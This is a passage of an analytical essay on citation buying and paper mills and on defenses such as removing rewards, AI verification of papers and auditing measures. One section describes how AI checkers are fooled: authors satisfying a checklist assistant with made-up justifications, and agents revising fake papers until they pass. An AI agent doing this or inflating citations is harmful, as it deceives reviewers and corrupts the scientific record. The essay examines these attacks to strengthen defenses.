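A university can remove the profit from buying citations by no longer paying its staff for them. If it pays $50 per citation, a staff member who buys citations for $3 each makes $47 on each one, but without the payment they lose $3. This defense doesn't require detecting bought citations, and it works equally well against people and agents.

The evidence that removing rewards would reduce gaming is indirect. Italian engineers cited themselves more after their country attached rewards to citations, which suggests that removing the rewards would help, though habits might persist. A milder option is to make rewards depend less on the measure. For example, a funder could draw lots among all applicants who pass a modest standard, so that extra citations would matter only to those just below it. Some of the strongest applicants would lose grants they would otherwise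 have won, and gaming would concentrate around the threshold.

### Verification by AI

Most of these defenses still require someone to check the entries, and there are too few people to do it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI should help by testing papers' claims instead of imitating human reviewers. Overworked reviewers rely on superficial signs of quality, so a model trained to predict their scores would copy their mistakes and make those signs easier for authors to optimize.

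Their model has a true value T for each paper and a quick judgment that equals T plus an error Δ. Reviewers check a share q of papers thoroughly and judge the others quickly. If r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of T, the paper gives the correlation between scores and true value as

1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r).

The share of papers checked thoroughly, q, depends on reviewers' capacity. If they can thoroughly check 1,000 papers a year and receive 5,000, q is 20%. The cost that matters in the model is that of a decisive check, which equals the cost of checking divided by how conclusive the evidence is. A $100 test that is half conclusive therefore counts as $200.

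The formula doesn't quite fit the situation the paper describes, because it assumes every paper gets a blend of a thorough check and a quick judgment. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and the others not at all, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlation falls faster at first. The table shows both versions for a capacity of 1,000 checks and an r of 3.

| Papers submitted | Share checked | Correlation, published formula | Correlation, some papers checked fully |
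|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The main argument still holds after the correction. If AI raised capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 checks for 10,000 submitted papers, the correlation would rise from 0.52 to 0.63. The correction also shows that a venue loses much of its accuracy as soon as it leaves some papers unchecked.

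In the second part of the model, authors divide their effort between sound work and work that merely looks good. Looking good brings a return only when nobody checks the paper, so its return is (1 − q)γ, where q is the share of papers reviewers check and γ measures how easy appearances are to improve. Suppose γ is 2.5, and the return on sound work starts at 2 and falls steadily to zero as the author puts all their effort into it. If reviewers check every paper, the author puts all their effort into sound work. If they check 60% of papers, the author puts in half, and if they check 20% or fewer, the author puts in none.

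You et al. conclude that peer review will collapse by default if submissions and easy imitation keep growing while checking capacity stays fixed. They call this a "mathematical inevitability", which overstates the result. Their model holds the return on sound work fixed, although AI raises that return by making honest research easier too. The model also assumes that authors care only about their scores and that thorough checks are always right. Finally, it treats errors in quick judgments as unrelated to quality, although paper mills may be better than good scientists at producing superficial signs of quality.

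You et al. make practical proposals that don't depend on a coming collapse. They want AI to link each claim to its evidence, rerun code, repeat experiments with different random seeds, and look for conditions under which a result fails. Papers without the material needed for these checks would not reach full review. Venues would also thoroughly audit a random sample of accepted papers.

Random audits deter cheating only if failing one costs more than the publication is worth. Suppose a venue audits 5% of accepted papers and acceptance is worth $5,000. If a failed audit merely cancels that benefit, a cheat still gains $4,750 on average. It would take an extra penalty worth $95,000 to wipe out that gain. Yet You and colleagues want audits to be "corrective rather than punitive", which is hard to reconcile with their hope that even rare audits will deter fabrication. Fear for their reputation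 might deter an established scientist, but a cheat who publishes under an invented name puts no reputation at risk.

### Can the checkers be gamed?

You et al. describe a cautionary example from NeurIPS, another AI conference, which in 2024 tried an AI assistant that helped authors complete a checklist of good practices. Compliance improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that such weaknesses are still a problem.

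An author can also test a paper against a checker before submitting it. If a fake paper has a 20% chance of passing, an agent that tests ten versions has about an 89% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. You et al. want checking tools to be open and shared. This would save every venue from building its own, but it would also let agents revise fake papers until they pass. A venue could limit this by keeping some tests secret.

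Some checks are harder to game than others. A good explanation can fool a program that asks an author to explain a result. A program that reruns the code is harder to fool, although code can reproduce a table from invented data. AI verification should be better at catching fabricated references than bought citations, which usually point to real papers.

Checking also burdens authors. A laboratory with plenty of computing power can repeat an experiment with 50 random seeds, while a poorer one may be able to afford only three. You et al. therefore suggest cheap tests and shared equipment. They also warn that checking can become a ritual in which authors produce documents that meet the requirements without showing whether the work is right.

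So far, conferences have mostly used AI to help write reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML that barred some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. The difference in rules had almost no effect on scores or decisions. In a survey afterward, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of the others admitted at least one forbidden use. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of AI use. It also didn't test the verification that You and colleagues propose. The AISTATS 2027 *Call for Papers* promises authors an AI review alongside the human ones, which could help them find errors but doesn't by itself test any claims.

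### Checking whether the measure still works

A steward can catch thousands of manipulators and still not know whether its measure has become less accurate. Gasser and colleagues, writing about the evaluation of AI models, propose that overseers regularly test their own instruments. When a benchmark stops being useful, evaluators usually build a harder one. Gasser and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because the new benchmark will stop being useful too, and nobody will have learned why the old one did.

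Under one proposal, overseers would publish several measures instead of one combined score, so that a gain in one couldn't hide a loss in another. Evaluators with different incentives would check whether each measure still tracks what it should. They would look for signs of decay, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top models that become hard to tell apart, leaked questions, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. Each measure would expire on a set date unless a review showed that it still worked.

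For citation counts, the review could take a random sample of papers and compare their counts with the judgments of experts who haven't seen them. A steward would need roughly 1,000 papers before a drop in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4, and 1,000 after it, to have about an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If three experts each spent two hours on every paper, one round would take 6,000 hours and cost $300,000 at $50 an hour. A large index could afford this, and the results would help show whether citation counts still track expert judgment, which yearly counts of punished journals don't measure.

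The warning signs are ambiguous on their own. For example, top models may become hard to tell apart because they are equally good. Gasser and colleagues say that every measure decays under enough pressure, but Brazil's exam became more informative as the stakes rose. An expiration date that triggers a review seems reasonable, but it seems harmful to automatically end a measure that still works. Expert judgment can drift too, especially if the experts start asking the same language models for advice. Gasser and colleagues concede that existing institutions can't yet do this kind of work.

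### Repair, replace or stop using the measures

The best argument for repairing public measures is that they only have to be better than what people would use instead. They are easy to consult, they apply the same rule to everyone, and outsiders can inspect them. A committee member's private opinion has none of these advantages. The people who maintain a measure can also correct old counts by removing a paper mill's citations. Someone who takes this view can accept that every defense misses some gaming and still expect several together to make gaming more trouble than it is worth for most people.

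Others would replace the measures with direct evaluation. A committee can read a paper to judge whether it is good, and can question the author if it doubts their understanding. An agent that inflates its owner's citation count doesn't help the owner answer those questions. ICLR says that judging a finding's importance depends on the taste of a research community, which no count can fully capture.

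The main obstacle to reading applicants' work is time. If 200 people apply for a job and each sends three papers that take two hours to read, each reader needs 1,200 hours. Reading only the work of ten finalists takes 60 hours, but the finalists then have to be selected some other way. Evaluators also tend to look at applicants' records when they can't judge the proposals. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) discusses a proposal by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon to put more weight on applicants' teams and past research, now that AI has made applications easy to polish. Rees and Wilsdon recognize that this favors people who already have funding, and suggest protections such as setting aside money for particular groups.

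Trattner and LaRosa cite research by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt on early-career applicants in the Netherlands who had nearly identical review scores but fell on opposite sides of the funding line. Over the next eight years, those just above the line received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because those below applied less often. Trattner and LaRosa suggest small preparation grants for people who have worthwhile questions but don't yet have the data or partners to compete. These grants would make direct evaluation fairer, but they would also add another set of applications to evaluate.

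Some reformers want institutions to stop using certain measures. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which editors and publishers began in 2012, asks institutions not to judge individual papers or scientists by the impact factor. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) goes further. Its members sign a 2022 agreement to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgment, abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index, and avoid relying on university rankings in research assessment. Neither calls for a ban on all numbers, and CoARA allows responsible use of indicators to support peer review.

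The strongest reason to stop rewarding a measure is that the reward causes the gaming. Removing the reward protects the record itself, including the reference lists that scientists use to find earlier work.

Richardson applies this argument to Google Scholar. He writes that if its developers were serious about integrity, they would remove citation metrics from researchers' profiles and from the pages that list experts by subject. He objects that the market for fake citations rewards scientists who can pay for the markers of success. Without the metrics, people could still look up which papers cite a work. They would lose only the totals that make a profile easy to rank. Other websites might calculate those totals instead, but a number that was harder to find would probably be a less attractive target.

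Defenders of public numbers reply that these measures help people whom experts overlook. A chemist at an obscure university may have no famous supervisor to recommend her, but she can point to 300 citations from strangers. Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger (2024) found some support for this argument in *Measuring Science*, a study of the first large citation index. In the 1960s the index covered only some journals and years, so departments could see only some of a scientist's citations. The visible citations predicted moves to better departments more strongly than the others did, and highly cited scientists who worked at lower-ranked departments or came from minorities benefited most.

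Those departments were using a new index that few people yet had reason to game. When 100 citations cost $300, the chemist's 300 citations are weaker evidence than they once would have been, and this hurts her more than a rival with famous friends. Helping outsiders is therefore a reason to keep a well-defended measure, but a much weaker reason to keep Google Scholar's totals, which have almost no defenses. Richardson's proposal seems right for those totals unless Google starts checking. Repairing a selective index seems better than removing it, provided committees use the numbers to find candidates and read their work before choosing one.

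### Who should pay the stewards

Graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the peer reviewing in science, nearly always for free (Verma 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The AI conference AAAI had a program committee of 28,000 people for nearly 29,000 submissions in 2026, three times as many people as the year before. A steward that has to investigate fraud can't rely on volunteers in the same way, because investigations are slow and unpleasant, and sometimes lead to lawsuits.

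Investigators would not cost much. In the earlier example, a steward that tested a million papers needed 124 investigators when a tenth of the papers were manipulated. If each investigator cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $12.4 million, or $12.40 per paper.

Charging authors $12.40 would be simple, but the steward would then earn more from every additional paper, including fakes. Publishers could pay instead, but they want high numbers for their own journals. If readers paid through subscriptions, the steward would have a reason to keep the data accurate, but people at poor institutions would lose access. A free service such as Google Scholar keeps access open, but dissatisfied readers have no payment to withhold.

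The universities and funders that use the measures to hand out jobs and money are the fairest candidates to pay for defending them. They create much of the reward for gaming, and as Frankel and Kartik's model shows, each new use of a measure can make it less informative for those who already relied on it. Split among 5,000 institutions, $12.4 million comes to $2,480 each, far less than the cost of one bad appointment. But each institution would be tempted to use the measures and let the others pay, so funders would probably have to collect the money as a condition of their grants.

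Public funding would avoid this problem but has its own risks. Richardson warns that publicly funded services that organize scientific information have become unstable. Long funding terms would help stabilize them. A government that pays for a measure may also want its own universities to score well, so a separate body, with a budget that didn't depend on its findings, could run the accuracy reviews that Gasser and colleagues propose.
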